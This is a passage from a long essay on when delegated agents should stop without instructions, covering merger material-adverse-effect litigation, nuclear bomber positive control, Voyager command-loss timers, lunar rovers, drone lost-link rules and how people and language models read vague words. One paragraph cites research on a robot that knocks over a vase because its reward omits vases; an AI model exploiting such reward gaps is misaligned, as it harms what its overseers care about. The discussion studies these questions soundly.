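In 2007, Hexion agreed to buy Huntsman, another chemical company, but it wanted to back out after Huntsman's poor start to 2008. The court considered the whole year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Huntsman forecast that these would be 7% lower than in 2007, and Hexion forecast that they would be 11% lower. The judge did not think either drop came close to a material adverse effect. The sale still fell through because the banks refused to provide the money, and Huntsman settled for $1 billion.

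CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise Discusses Delaware Chancery Ruling on a Material Adverse Event* (2018) describes *Akorn* as the first case in memory in which a Delaware court let a buyer leave a public-company merger because of a material adverse effect. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision that December. Akorn filed for bankruptcy in 2020, which is consistent with Laster's view that its troubles would last, although losing its buyer probably hurt it too.

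To apply a test of whether harm will last, the buyer has to wait for evidence. Akorn reported its first disastrous quarter in July 2017, and Fresenius gave notice nine months later. Fresenius could wait that long because it had not yet paid for the company. If it had been losing money every day, a year's evidence would have come too late to be much use. A commander deciding whether to hold a river line could not use such a test.

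### When words are cheaper than numbers

Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, which leaves more to be decided when it is applied. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules are therefore a better choice for situations that come up often.

Suppose that lawyers charge $80,000 more to draft a good numerical trigger than a vague one, and that applying the vague one costs $20,000 more each time. The numerical trigger recovers its extra drafting cost after four uses. A lender tests a covenant every quarter, so a five-year loan needs twenty tests, and many other borrowers can use a similar formula. The parties to an acquisition use their clause at most once. This difference fits Kaplow's argument well, and the argument also suggests that an overseer who sends out many similar agents should put more effort into drafting a numerical trigger than one who sends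 out a single agent.

In Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi's model in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), every additional detail costs something to write, so even parties who foresee everything leave gaps. They may write an obligation that stays the same when circumstances change, which Battigalli and Maggi call rigidity, or let a party choose what to do, which they call discretion. A typical loan has both. The limit of four times earnings is the same in a boom and a recession, and below it the borrower runs its business much as it likes.

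Leaving a gap in a contract can cost less than negotiating a clause to fill it, as may have been the case with the *Mangola*'s papers. If a clause about quarantined ports costs $50,000 to negotiate, and there is a 1% chance that leaving it out would cost $2 million, the expected saving from including it is only $20,000.

But the cost of drafting a more precise clause is too small to explain the vagueness in a $4.75 billion acquisition. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), Albert Choi and George Triantis argued that parties to acquisitions may prefer a vague clause because it is expensive to litigate. A buyer who merely regrets the price will usually not want to pay for a lawsuit it expects to lose, but a buyer whose target has collapsed has a good chance of winning and will litigate. A court can also consider everything that has come to light since the signing, whereas a number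 chosen in advance captures only part of what matters.

For example, suppose that a buyer would save $1 billion by leaving the deal and that a lawsuit costs $50 million. With a 2% chance of winning, suing is worth $20 million on average before costs, so the buyer stays. With a 60% chance, it is worth $600 million, so the buyer sues. If the clause allowed withdrawal after a 20% fall in quarterly earnings, a buyer with regrets could wait for one bad quarter and leave for almost nothing.

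A buyer can threaten to sue without intending to follow through. The seller's staff and customers may leave while the dispute lasts, so the seller may accept a lower price even if it would probably win. Slack and Glasser (2018), in *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*, expected the ruling to give buyers more leverage of this kind. In 2020 the luxury group LVMH tried to get out of buying the jeweller Tiffany, arguing among other things that the pandemic had caused a material adverse effect. The two sides sued each other, then settled on a price about $425 million lower. No court ruled on the clause, so nobody knows whether LVMH had a good case or was bluffing.

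Vagueness can also make people stop too rarely. According to Slack and Glasser, many lawyers had come to believe before *Akorn* that a court would never find a material adverse effect. A buyer who received that advice might have completed a ruinous purchase that it was entitled to abandon. Choi and Triantis's argument therefore works best where courts have decided enough cases for both sides to estimate their odds in court, and neither side is much more desperate than the other to avoid a trial.

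### Letting the agent decide and keeping an exit

An overseer can also leave the trigger out of the contract, let the agent decide, and keep the right to end the relationship afterwards. Bester and Krähmer (2013), in *Exit Options and the Allocation of Authority*, considered an agent who knows the facts and disagrees with the overseer about what to do, in a setting where both can see the decision but no court could enforce a particular one. They found that the overseer should always give the decision to the agent and keep an exit option, however large the disagreement.

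Suppose the decision is a date, the agent prefers one four weeks later than the overseer does, and each side's loss is the square of the number of weeks between the chosen date and its preferred date. Choosing either side's preferred date causes a combined loss of 16. Choosing the date halfway between causes a loss of 4 for each side, for a total of 8, which is the lowest possible. The contract sets the payments so that the overseer is indifferent between continuing and leaving at the halfway date. If the agent picks any later date, she leaves and he pays a penalty large enough to deter him from doing so. A separate schedule of payments gives him an incentive to report truthfully.

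This does not work in reverse. If the overseer made the decision and the agent had the option to exit, the agent would have to be indifferent between staying and leaving, whatever the facts were. The contract could then no longer reward him for reporting those facts truthfully.

The result seems to contradict Grenadier and colleagues, who found that headquarters never gains by letting a late-biased manager decide when to close a plant. The difference is that Bester and Krähmer let the overseer leave before the project is complete and allow large payments in both directions, whereas a plant manager could not pay a penalty worth a factory. Their model also leaves out communication delay. An overseer who learns of a bad decision four days late can still punish the agent, so the threat may still restrain him, but leaving no longer prevents the losses from those four days.

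*Delegation of Authority as an Optimal (In)Complete Contract* (Roider, 2006) studies two parties who share the same information, one of whom can invest to make an asset more valuable. Under certain conditions on how each party benefits from the asset, giving the investor authority over its use and fixing a payment works as well as any contract the two could write, however elaborate. If the investor might then invest too much, the contract may have to forbid some choices. The two parties in this model always renegotiate to reach the best decision once they know the facts, as a lender and a borrower in the same city might, but a distant agent who has lost contact could not.

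### What courts and custom supply

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield applied these ideas to machines in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They argue that the goal or reward a designer gives an AI system is incomplete for the same reasons a contract is. The designer cannot foresee every situation, and some of what she cares about is too hard to specify.

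Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker with the same instruction would walk around the vase, though his contract doesn't cover vases either, because he knows that his employer would object and that a court or his colleagues would take her side. The two researchers conclude that designers cannot solve the problem just by writing better rewards, and that machines will need some way to fill gaps as people do, from the norms and institutions around them.

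For human parties, courts supply much of what a short clause leaves out. They gave "material" a meaning that lawyers could look up before the next deal. They read in terms the parties would presumably have agreed to, as the judges did for cargo owners. They can also make witnesses testify and order the loser to pay. Custom and reputation help too. Chava and Roberts found that after a breach, companies with a new lender cut their quarterly investment by 1.7% of capital, compared with only 0.2% for those with a long-standing lender. The long-standing lenders may have known which borrowers to trust, though companies that keep the same lender for years may also be sounder.

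A distant human agent, such as a ship's master in the Azores, could not consult a court, but he knew roughly how one would judge him, and he had wages and a reputation to lose. A language model has probably read many court opinions and may recognise a custom as readily as a lawyer does, but a penalty means little to it because it has no money to lose. The company that operates the model does have money to lose, so a court can still give the company a reason to write the instruction carefully and check how the model interprets it.

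An overseer can do part of a court's work herself by deciding some cases before the agent leaves. Beside the words "serious losses", she could describe half a dozen invented situations and say whether she would want the agent to stop in each. This would give the agent something like the precedents Laster had in *Akorn*, and writing them may show her that she does not yet know what she wants. She could also name someone on site to judge whether the condition has been met, as the surveyors did with the rags at Cowes. Neither method gives her a hearing after the facts are known, where a judge can ask both sides what the words were meant to do. Akorn and Fresenius got such a hearing within six months of the withdrawal, before any of the purchase money had been paid.

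## Bombers, spacecraft and drones that lose contact

A bomber crew over the Arctic or a probe far beyond Neptune may be unable to reach anybody. People who send out such agents often make the loss of contact itself the trigger. If no message arrives by a certain time or place, the agent does something its overseer chose beforehand. Air forces, space engineers and drone makers have chosen very different defaults.

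### Bombers that turned back without an order

In the 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept part of its bomber force ready to take off within minutes, because a surprise attack would destroy any aircraft still on the ground. But its warnings of an attack were unreliable, and SAC could safely launch bombers on a doubtful warning only if it could reliably recall them.

Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, proposed a procedure for bombers in the mid-1950s. The bombers would take off on warning and fly towards their targets to a set point outside Soviet territory. Each crew would turn back at that point unless it had received a coded order to continue. The Air Force called this procedure Fail Safe and later renamed it positive control, because a crew needed a positive order to attack. It became widely known in April 1958, when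 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders.

Some invented figures show why SAC used positive control, under which crews turn back unless ordered to attack, instead of sending them to attack and recalling them if the alarm was false. Suppose SAC launches 100 bombers on a false alarm, and each crew has an independent 1% chance of missing any message. If crews attack unless recalled, there is a 63% chance that at least one attacks. Under positive control, none does. In a real war, about one crew in a hundred under positive control would miss the order to attack and fly home, but that does far less harm than a mistaken attack.

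The same reasoning gives a general test. Let p be the chance that the overseer would order a halt if she could get through, F the harm done by a false stop, and G the harm done by going on wrongly. Halting is the better default when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + G)

If wrongly continuing does a thousand times as much harm as wrongly stopping, the agent should stop even when there is only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the overseer wants it to.

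Positive control worked only because a bomber could turn round with enough fuel to get home. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled, so SAC could not launch missiles on a doubtful warning. Keeping bombers waiting in the air was also dangerous. During the 1960s SAC had some armed bombers in the air at all times. One collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium, and after the second, SAC stopped flying these patrols with nuclear weapons aboard.

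### Authority to fire when nobody answers

An enemy could also exploit positive control by killing the president or cutting his communications, so that nobody sent the order to attack. In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the use of nuclear weapons in advance, and by the end of 1959 his staff had turned the authorization into detailed instructions for a few senior commanders. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published the instructions in 2001. They allowed a commander to use nuclear weapons against an attack when the "urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out a decision by the president or his successor.

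Silence therefore had opposite effects at different levels of command. A bomber crew that heard nothing went home, while a commander who saw an attack and could not reach the president could act alone. The commander's condition, like the necessity test for a ship's master, is a standard that leaves open how long he must keep trying the telephone and how sure he must be that the attack is real. A judge could at least review the master's decision later and award compensation.

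In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that under these instructions a subordinate facing a substantial Soviet military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if communications failed at either end. Kennedy left the instructions in force. By 1968 a plan code-named Furtherance called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was an accident. That October, President Lyndon Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

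The political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying problem as the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order, and never to go off without it. Measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. In 1962, for example, the United States began fitting some weapons with coded locks. A lock stops an officer from using a weapon on his own initiative, but it also makes the weapon useless if the code never arrives. Giving the officer authority in advance lets him use the weapon when he has lost contact, but makes it easier for him to use it when leaders don't want him to.

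The dilemma is harder here than in most delegation because an enemy can cut off contact deliberately. If losing contact disarms the agent, the enemy has an incentive to attack communications first. Eisenhower's instructions weakened that incentive, but because they were secret, they could deter only an enemy who guessed they existed.

Losing contact can also cause a false alarm. On 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters lost its lines to the early-warning radar at Thule and to the air-defence headquarters in Colorado at the same moment, as might happen in an attack. Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that SAC told its alert crews to prepare for take-off. Then the crew of a bomber flying near Thule reported by radio that the base was still there. A motor had overheated at a telephone relay station in Colorado, and all the supposedly separate lines ran through it. The bomber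 crew could still report because their radio did not depend on that station.

Other nuclear powers have looked for evidence beyond a loss of contact. A British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it if an attack has destroyed the government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system that let officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership had already activated the system, there were signs of nuclear explosions, and contact had been lost. Each extra condition makes an unwanted launch less likely, but it could also prevent a wanted one.

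### Voyager's command-loss timer

A space probe's communication lag can be far longer than a bomber's, even though no enemy is trying to silence it. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, as Greenwood reported in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (2026). A radio signal now takes 24 hours each way, so if something breaks on board, at least two days pass before a command responding to it can arrive.

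Each Voyager carries a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts whenever the probe receives a command. According to *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, a project document, engineers lengthened the timers from four weeks to six in October 1995 for Voyager 1 and in January 1996 for Voyager 2. The timers were still set to six weeks when Matsumoto (2016) described the probes' software in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*. At Voyager 1's present distance, six weeks is long enough to send a message and receive a reply 21 times.

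When the timer runs out, the probe acts as if its receiving equipment has failed. A stored program then tries different combinations of the main and spare hardware. If a command gets through, the program stops and keeps the combination that worked. If none does, the program runs four times in all and then switches itself off permanently.

By then the probe has begun to follow a set of instructions called the Backup Mission Load, which adapts it to working without Earth:

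- Two weeks after the timer first runs out, the probe cancels manoeuvres that would need fresh data from the ground. If it is in the middle of a special programme of observations, it finishes that first.
- After 23 weeks, 4 days and 3 hours, it shuts down the platform that carries its cameras and prepares the remaining instruments to keep collecting data.

The second stage comes almost seven months after the last command. With the old four-week timer, it would have come about eight weeks sooner, because the program apparently waits another full timer period between attempts.

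The Voyagers' fallback, the Backup Mission Load, is to continue a reduced mission. A probe that can no longer receive commands can often still transmit, so stopping would waste good measurements. Engineers also stored directions for pointing each antenna at Earth, initially to 2020 for Voyager 1 and 2017 for Voyager 2. As of 2016, neither probe had needed the fallback.

### How long should the timer be?

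Voyager 2 had a much shorter timer in its first year. In April 1978 the flight team, busy with Voyager 1, let a week pass without sending it a command. The timer ran out, and the probe switched from its working receiver to the spare. A component in the spare had failed, so it could pick up signals only in a very narrow band of frequencies, which shifted with the receiver's temperature. After twelve hours the probe switched back to the first receiver, which failed completely about half an hour later. A week later the timer ran out again and switched the probe back to the damaged spare.

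Engineers have used that spare receiver ever since. The first receiver might have failed anyway, but a false alarm started the sequence. Engineers created the Backup Mission Load after this episode because Voyager 2 had only one working receiver left.

A longer timer makes a needless response much less likely. The Voyager team tries to send a reset every week, but can do so only when NASA can spare one of its largest antennas. The team usually cannot check right away that the reset has arrived. Suppose each weekly reset has an independent 30% chance of failing to reach the probe, and a timer of n weeks runs out after n failures in a row. The average time until a needless response is then (1/0.3ⁿ − 1)/0.7 weeks.

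| Length of timer | Average time until a needless response |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 3.4 years |
| 6 weeks | 38 years |

The 30% failure rate is invented, and real failures tend to cluster. The only antenna that can send commands to Voyager 2 is in Canberra, and NASA closed it for repairs in March 2020. Voyager 2 received no commands until a test at the end of October. A timer left at six weeks would have run out in the spring. An overseer who plans a period of silence therefore has to change the default before it starts.

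The drawback of a long timer is that a probe with a broken receiver does nothing about the fault for weeks. This delay does little harm to a Voyager, since its stored routine repeats the same observations, but it can do more harm to other spacecraft. Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, flew past moons on fixed dates and would have missed some of them during six weeks of silence. On spacecraft built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the timer usually runs for several days, according to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*.

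Regular messages also make silence easier to interpret. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent's receiver has broken. If its overseer writes only when she has something to say, which is in half of all weeks, a silent week raises the chance of a broken receiver to 2%. If she sends a message every week, and 99% of them arrive when the receiver works, one silent week raises it to 50% and a second to 99%. The agent then has good reason to think that she cannot reach it, though it still does not know what she would want it to do.

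### Safe mode, and the wrong moment to stop

Most JPL spacecraft also have a safe mode, a stored response to many kinds of faults. The spacecraft switches off nonessential equipment, turns so that it will not overheat or freeze, sets up a basic radio link and abandons its current programme. It then waits for instructions. Engineers on Earth can take their time to diagnose the fault, because a spacecraft in safe mode should stay in a known condition.

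When Cassini's command-loss timer ran out, the spacecraft went into safe mode, pointed its main antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it switched to spare radio equipment one step at a time, with pauses of five to seven hours. A signal from Saturn takes well over an hour to reach Earth, so each pause left time for a reply. The same pauses would be far too short for Voyager 1 if its engineers needed to see the result of one change before sending a command.

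Cassini repeated this cycle until a command arrived. Morgan notes that this is an exception, because engineers normally make a fault response switch itself off after its last step, in case a false alarm triggered it. An orbiter that receives no more commands has little to lose by continuing to look for a working receiver. The Voyagers stop after four attempts because they have another plan that still produces data.

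JPL's general rule is to leave a fault to the ground team if the team has time to respond. Some faults on Cassini would have developed too quickly for that. For example, if a valve had failed to close after the spacecraft raised the pressure in its fuel tanks, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first reading arrived on Earth.

Stopping is sometimes more dangerous than continuing. A probe braking to enter orbit has one chance, and if it goes into safe mode with its engine off, it flies past the planet. JPL's designers put completing such a manoeuvre ahead of the spacecraft's safety, so any fault response must finish the critical sequence on time before it protects the hardware.

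A protective response can also cause the loss of contact it is meant to prevent. In October 2024, Voyager 1's fault protection apparently switched the spacecraft from its main transmitter to a much fainter one, unused since 1981. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* describes how engineers sent a command on 22 October to test this explanation and restored contact two days later.

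JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that two years later, antennas on Earth detected no signal from Voyager 1 on 18 and 19 October, and that the signal returned on the 20th before the team had sent any commands. One group of thrusters had gone offline and their backups had taken over, but engineers were still looking for the cause of the silence. It began and ended within two days, so a six-week timer cannot explain it.

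Then, on 14 November, Voyager 1 stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Antennas on Earth could still pick up its carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries data. Engineers could tell from this signal that the transmitter was working and the spacecraft's antenna was pointing at Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. They suspected the computer that prepares the data. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reported that they had not solved the problem by 27 November. A similar failure in November 2023 was not fully fixed until June 2024.

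Overseers can also give up too early. ARMADILLO, a small satellite built at the University of Texas, went into orbit in June 2019. According to McDonald and Lightsey in *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, its operators first made contact in January 2022, more than two and a half years later. They completed only part of their initial checks before the satellite fell out of orbit that September.

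As a further safeguard, Voyager 2 resets its orientation on fixed dates several times a year, whether or not it has detected a fault. In July 2023 engineers sent it a faulty command that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The next reset, in October, would have restored contact, but the team got a command through in early August by transmitting at high power.

### Rovers that can refuse an order

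The CADRE mission divides the decision to stop among several machines. NASA designed it to send three small rovers and a base station to the Moon's Reiner Gamma region, where the rovers would map the surface and drive in formation to take radar measurements. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the machines would work without a person directing each move.

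The software picks one of the four machines as leader, preferring the one furthest from overheating or running short of power. The leader plans for the whole group using reports that the others send every ten seconds, so its information can be out of date. Each rover therefore has a controller that checks the battery, temperature and other limits before and during each task. If an order arrives late, the controller checks whether the task is still possible and rejects it if not.

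This works well for conditions that a rover can measure on itself. Driving in formation is harder, because a rover may need to stop when another one has run into trouble. The stranded rover reports to the leader, which sends an "abort" message to the others. If that message is late, they keep driving without coordination for a while. Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suspect that no design can avoid it when messages take time. They cut the abort message down to a single task number to help it arrive quickly.

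Computer scientists have studied an extreme version of this, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, and a messenger between them may be captured. The first general sends a time but does not know whether it arrived, so he wants a confirmation. The second then does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and so on. If any messenger may be lost, no number of confirmations can guarantee that they act together.

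CADRE reduces the need for messages by giving each rover a timed corridor to drive in. As long as every rover stays inside its corridor, the formation holds without any rover having to report. Alternatively, each rover could stop unless the leader renewed its permission every few seconds. This would be positive control on a small scale, and some agent software uses expiring permissions in the same way. Expiring permissions would prevent a rover from driving on after a lost abort message, but every lost renewal would cause a false stop. On the Moon a halted rover is usually safe, though it uses up part of a short working period.

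A separate timer limits the damage from most other failures. It shuts down all four machines at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour, and the planning software has no control over it. The leader has to stop the driving and save the data before each shutdown. A rover that has lost contact can therefore keep working for at most 25 minutes.

The engineers tested the software in simulations and on rovers in a clean room and an outdoor yard. When one rover could not follow its corridor, all the rovers stopped as intended. These tests are good evidence that the logic works, but weaker evidence about how often an abort would arrive late among lunar rocks and dust.

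### A drone without its pilot

An aircraft cannot stop and wait in place like a lunar rover, so aviation rules for crewed flights generally require the pilot to continue if the radio fails. In the United States, a pilot who loses two-way contact while flying on instruments must land as soon as practicable if the weather is clear enough to fly by sight. Otherwise, she follows the route that controllers last assigned or told her to expect, or, failing that, the one in her flight plan. She also follows fixed rules about her altitude and when to begin her approach. Controllers know these rules, so they can keep other aircraft out of her way without speaking to her.

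A drone that loses its control link has no pilot on board to do any of this, so it needs a stored procedure. The usual choices are to return, hold position or land.

| Procedure | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Return to the starting point | The drone took off from a moving boat, or a hill stands in the way |
| Hold position | The link never comes back, and the battery runs out |
| Land immediately | The drone is over water, a road or a crowd |

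When they lose contact, many small drones hover for a few seconds in case the link recovers, then fly home. If the battery runs low, they land wherever they are.

The best fallback can change during a flight. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres a second in still air and has a 20-minute battery. With a wind of 5 metres a second behind it, it travels 5.4 kilometres in six minutes. If it then loses its link and turns back into the wind, it can cover only 4.2 kilometres in the remaining 14 minutes, and comes down more than a kilometre short. After the first five minutes, the drone can no longer get back, so its default should be to head for a landing place downwind.

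American rules for small drones set a standard without prescribing any of the three manoeuvres. The pilot must make sure that the aircraft will pose no undue hazard if she loses control of it for any reason. The European Union's product rules also leave the manoeuvre open, but they require manufacturers to give most classes of small drone a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less risk to other people. Larger unmanned aircraft that share airspace with airliners can set their transponders to code 7400, which controllers recognize as a lost link. The controllers then need to know the aircraft's stored route, because they cannot order it onto another one.

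A predictable procedure is useful only if the aircraft follows it. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout unmanned helicopter lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from southern Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its stored procedure. It flew 23 miles on its own and entered restricted airspace about 40 miles from Washington before operators regained control from another ground station. The Navy grounded its other Fire Scouts while it investigated.

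In an earlier accident, on 25 April 2006, a US border-patrol Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its operators cut the link on purpose. The control console had locked up, and the pilot moved to a second one. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The crew shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until somebody restored contact. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the aircraft could not climb without engine power. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, so the crew could not restore contact.

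## How people and language models read vague thresholds

A command-loss timer counts weeks and a stop-loss order compares prices, but an order to withdraw "if losses become heavy" depends on what the agent takes "heavy" to mean. Psychologists have mostly studied vague words for probability, such as "likely" and "possible", but their results give a rough idea of how differently two agents might read the same order.

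### Putting numbers on words

In the basic experiment, a researcher shows people a phrase and asks what probability it expresses. In 1967 Sarah Lichtenstein and Robert Newman got an average of 72% for "likely". In a 1982 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom, the middle half of the answers for the same word ran from 55% to 85%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined these and later studies into averages for 115 phrases, including these:

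| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% |
| Very likely | 85% |
| Likely | 66% |
| Possible | 46% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |

Because the gap between "likely" and "unlikely" is large, a trigger's wording can determine whether an agent stops. If the chance of success has dropped to 40%, an agent told to stop when success becomes unlikely will go on, but one told to go on only while success is likely will stop.

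Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tried to separate a word's meaning from people's own opinions. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought it was. The statements were too vague for anyone to know whether they were true. Each person read 28 sentences, two for each of 14 expressions. As a group, people put the expressions in a consistent order, but an individual's average for an expression typically differed from the group's by about nine points.

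"Possible" causes the most trouble. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and machines express doubt, reports that the word can refer to probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. It attributes these figures to two studies that measured different things. Mosteller and Youtz (1990) pooled 20 studies of what people understand by such words, while van Tiel and colleagues (2022) studied which words people choose to describe a given chance. The review does not say which study the 17% and 89% come from, or whether they are the most extreme answers or the edges of a typical range.

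The average also differs from Mosteller and Youtz's, which Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) put at about 37% in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They add that readers split into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%. Some people apparently take "possible" to mean that something can't be ruled out, and others that it is about as likely as not. The range of 17% to 89% is therefore good evidence that the word's meaning varies, but it does not measure how far apart two listeners will usually be.

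### Common events and bad outcomes

People also read the same probability word as a higher number when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, as Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986. An officer who has often been ambushed will therefore probably read "an ambush is likely" as a higher probability than an officer who has never been ambushed.

Later experiments compared equally common outcomes that differed in severity. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) found that people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia. Speakers often soften bad news out of politeness, and listeners correct for it. The correction is right only if the speaker was being polite. An overseer who reads "a breakthrough is possible" from a blunt scout may therefore order a halt too early. Moltke similarly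 had to guess whether Hentsch had softened his report by writing "serious".

### Working out what "heavy" means

"Heavy" and "serious" describe amounts, and linguists usually treat such words as thresholds. *Fixing free parameters*, a tutorial chapter, gives the example of "expensive", which means costing more than some price that depends on the context. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman (2017) proposed a model of how a listener finds the threshold when nobody has stated it. The listener assumes that the speaker chose the word because it was informative, and infers the threshold and the amount together. Linglib, an online library of formal models in linguistics, gives the rule as

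P(s, θ | u) ∝ P_S(u | s, θ) × P(s) × P(θ)

Here s is the amount, θ is the threshold and u is the word. P(s) and P(θ) are what the listener believed before hearing it. P_S is the probability that a sensible speaker would use the word, given that amount and that threshold:

P_S(u | s, θ) ∝ exp(α[log P_L(s | u, θ) − C(u)])

P_L is what a listener who knew the threshold would believe about the amount after hearing the word. C is the effort of saying the word, and α is how reliably the speaker picks the best option.

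Suppose an officer hears that losses on a mission were heavy. In his experience, 40% of missions lose a tenth of their troops, 30% lose two-tenths, 20% lose three-tenths and 10% lose four-tenths. He thinks the threshold for "heavy" is equally likely to be any of these four levels. The speaker could have said "heavy" or nothing. If α is 2 and C is 1.15, the probability that the speaker says "heavy" when it is true is about 1/(1 + 10G²), where G is the share of missions that reach the threshold. Each threshold's weight is that probability multiplied by G.

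| Threshold | Missions that reach it | Chance of saying "heavy" when true | Weight | Listener's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 9% | 0.091 | 19% |
| 20% | 60% | 22% | 0.130 | 28% |
| 30% | 30% | 53% | 0.158 | 34% |
| 40% | 10% | 91% | 0.091 | 19% |

If the threshold for "heavy" losses were 10%, every mission's losses would count as heavy, so the word would give the listener no information and the speaker would rarely use it. If the threshold were 40%, losses would seldom be high enough for the speaker to call them heavy. The listener therefore thinks 30% is the most likely threshold. Hearing "heavy" raises the listener's estimate of the loss from 20% to about 30%.

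A second officer might have had missions that were all a third as costly, with the same frequencies. Every amount in the calculation would then be a third as large, so he would settle on a threshold of 10%. Neither officer would have reasoned badly, and neither could tell from the word alone that the other read it differently.

Lassiter and Goodman's model concerns someone describing an amount he knows. An overseer who writes a trigger does not yet know the losses, so applying the model to orders extends it. The model also leaves out the mission's purpose. An agent told to hold a bridge until the main army has crossed should presumably accept more losses than one sent to scout it, regardless of the losses either is used to.

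### Ten days apart

Suppose both officers receive the order "Withdraw if losses become heavy", and losses start at zero and grow by 2 percentage points a day. The officer who reads "heavy" as 10% withdraws on day 5, and the one who reads it as 30% withdraws on day 15. If the overseer meant 20%, the first withdraws five days early and the second five days late.

The gap in days between the two officers' withdrawals is the difference between their thresholds divided by the daily loss. If losses grew by 20 points a day, the officers would withdraw only one day apart, but the second would still lose 20 points more than the first. A communication delay lasts a fixed number of days, so it adds more losses when they grow faster. Four days of lag add 8 points at 2 points a day and 40 points at 10 points a day. With these figures, the vague word can add more losses than the lag whenever losses grow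 by less than 5 points a day, so clearer wording helps most when a venture is failing slowly.

### What language models say the words mean

Belem and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of models with people, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They gave the sentences about Sonia and others to ten models, including GPT-4 and an early Gemini. Seven matched the most common human answers better than individual people did on average. GPT-4's averages differed from the human averages by 4.6 points, about half as much as a typical person's did. The two weakest models were off by more than 20 points, while random answers would have been off by about 25.

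Petridis and colleagues tested 19 newer or smaller models, from Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of eleven words and phrases expresses, on a scale with defined ends and a defined midpoint. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

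The models overrated both positive words and negative words such as "unlikely", so the results support a weaker claim than the abstract, which presents the upward bias as a problem with negative words. The extra bias for negative words averaged 2.1 points, and Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. Their human figures come from studies at least 36 years old, so some of the difference between models and people could be a change in how people use the words.

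They then tested whether each model was consistent. A model received a number, chose a word for it, and in a separate query turned that word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original, Claude Opus 4.5's within 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's within 15. Four small models were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the error of 25 from answering 50 every time. These models would be unreliable when one agent reports its losses in words and another has to act on them.

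Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its answers more consistent, but it also made the models differ more from one another. It introduced new mistakes too, such as when GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning once led it to give "impossible" a 90% probability.

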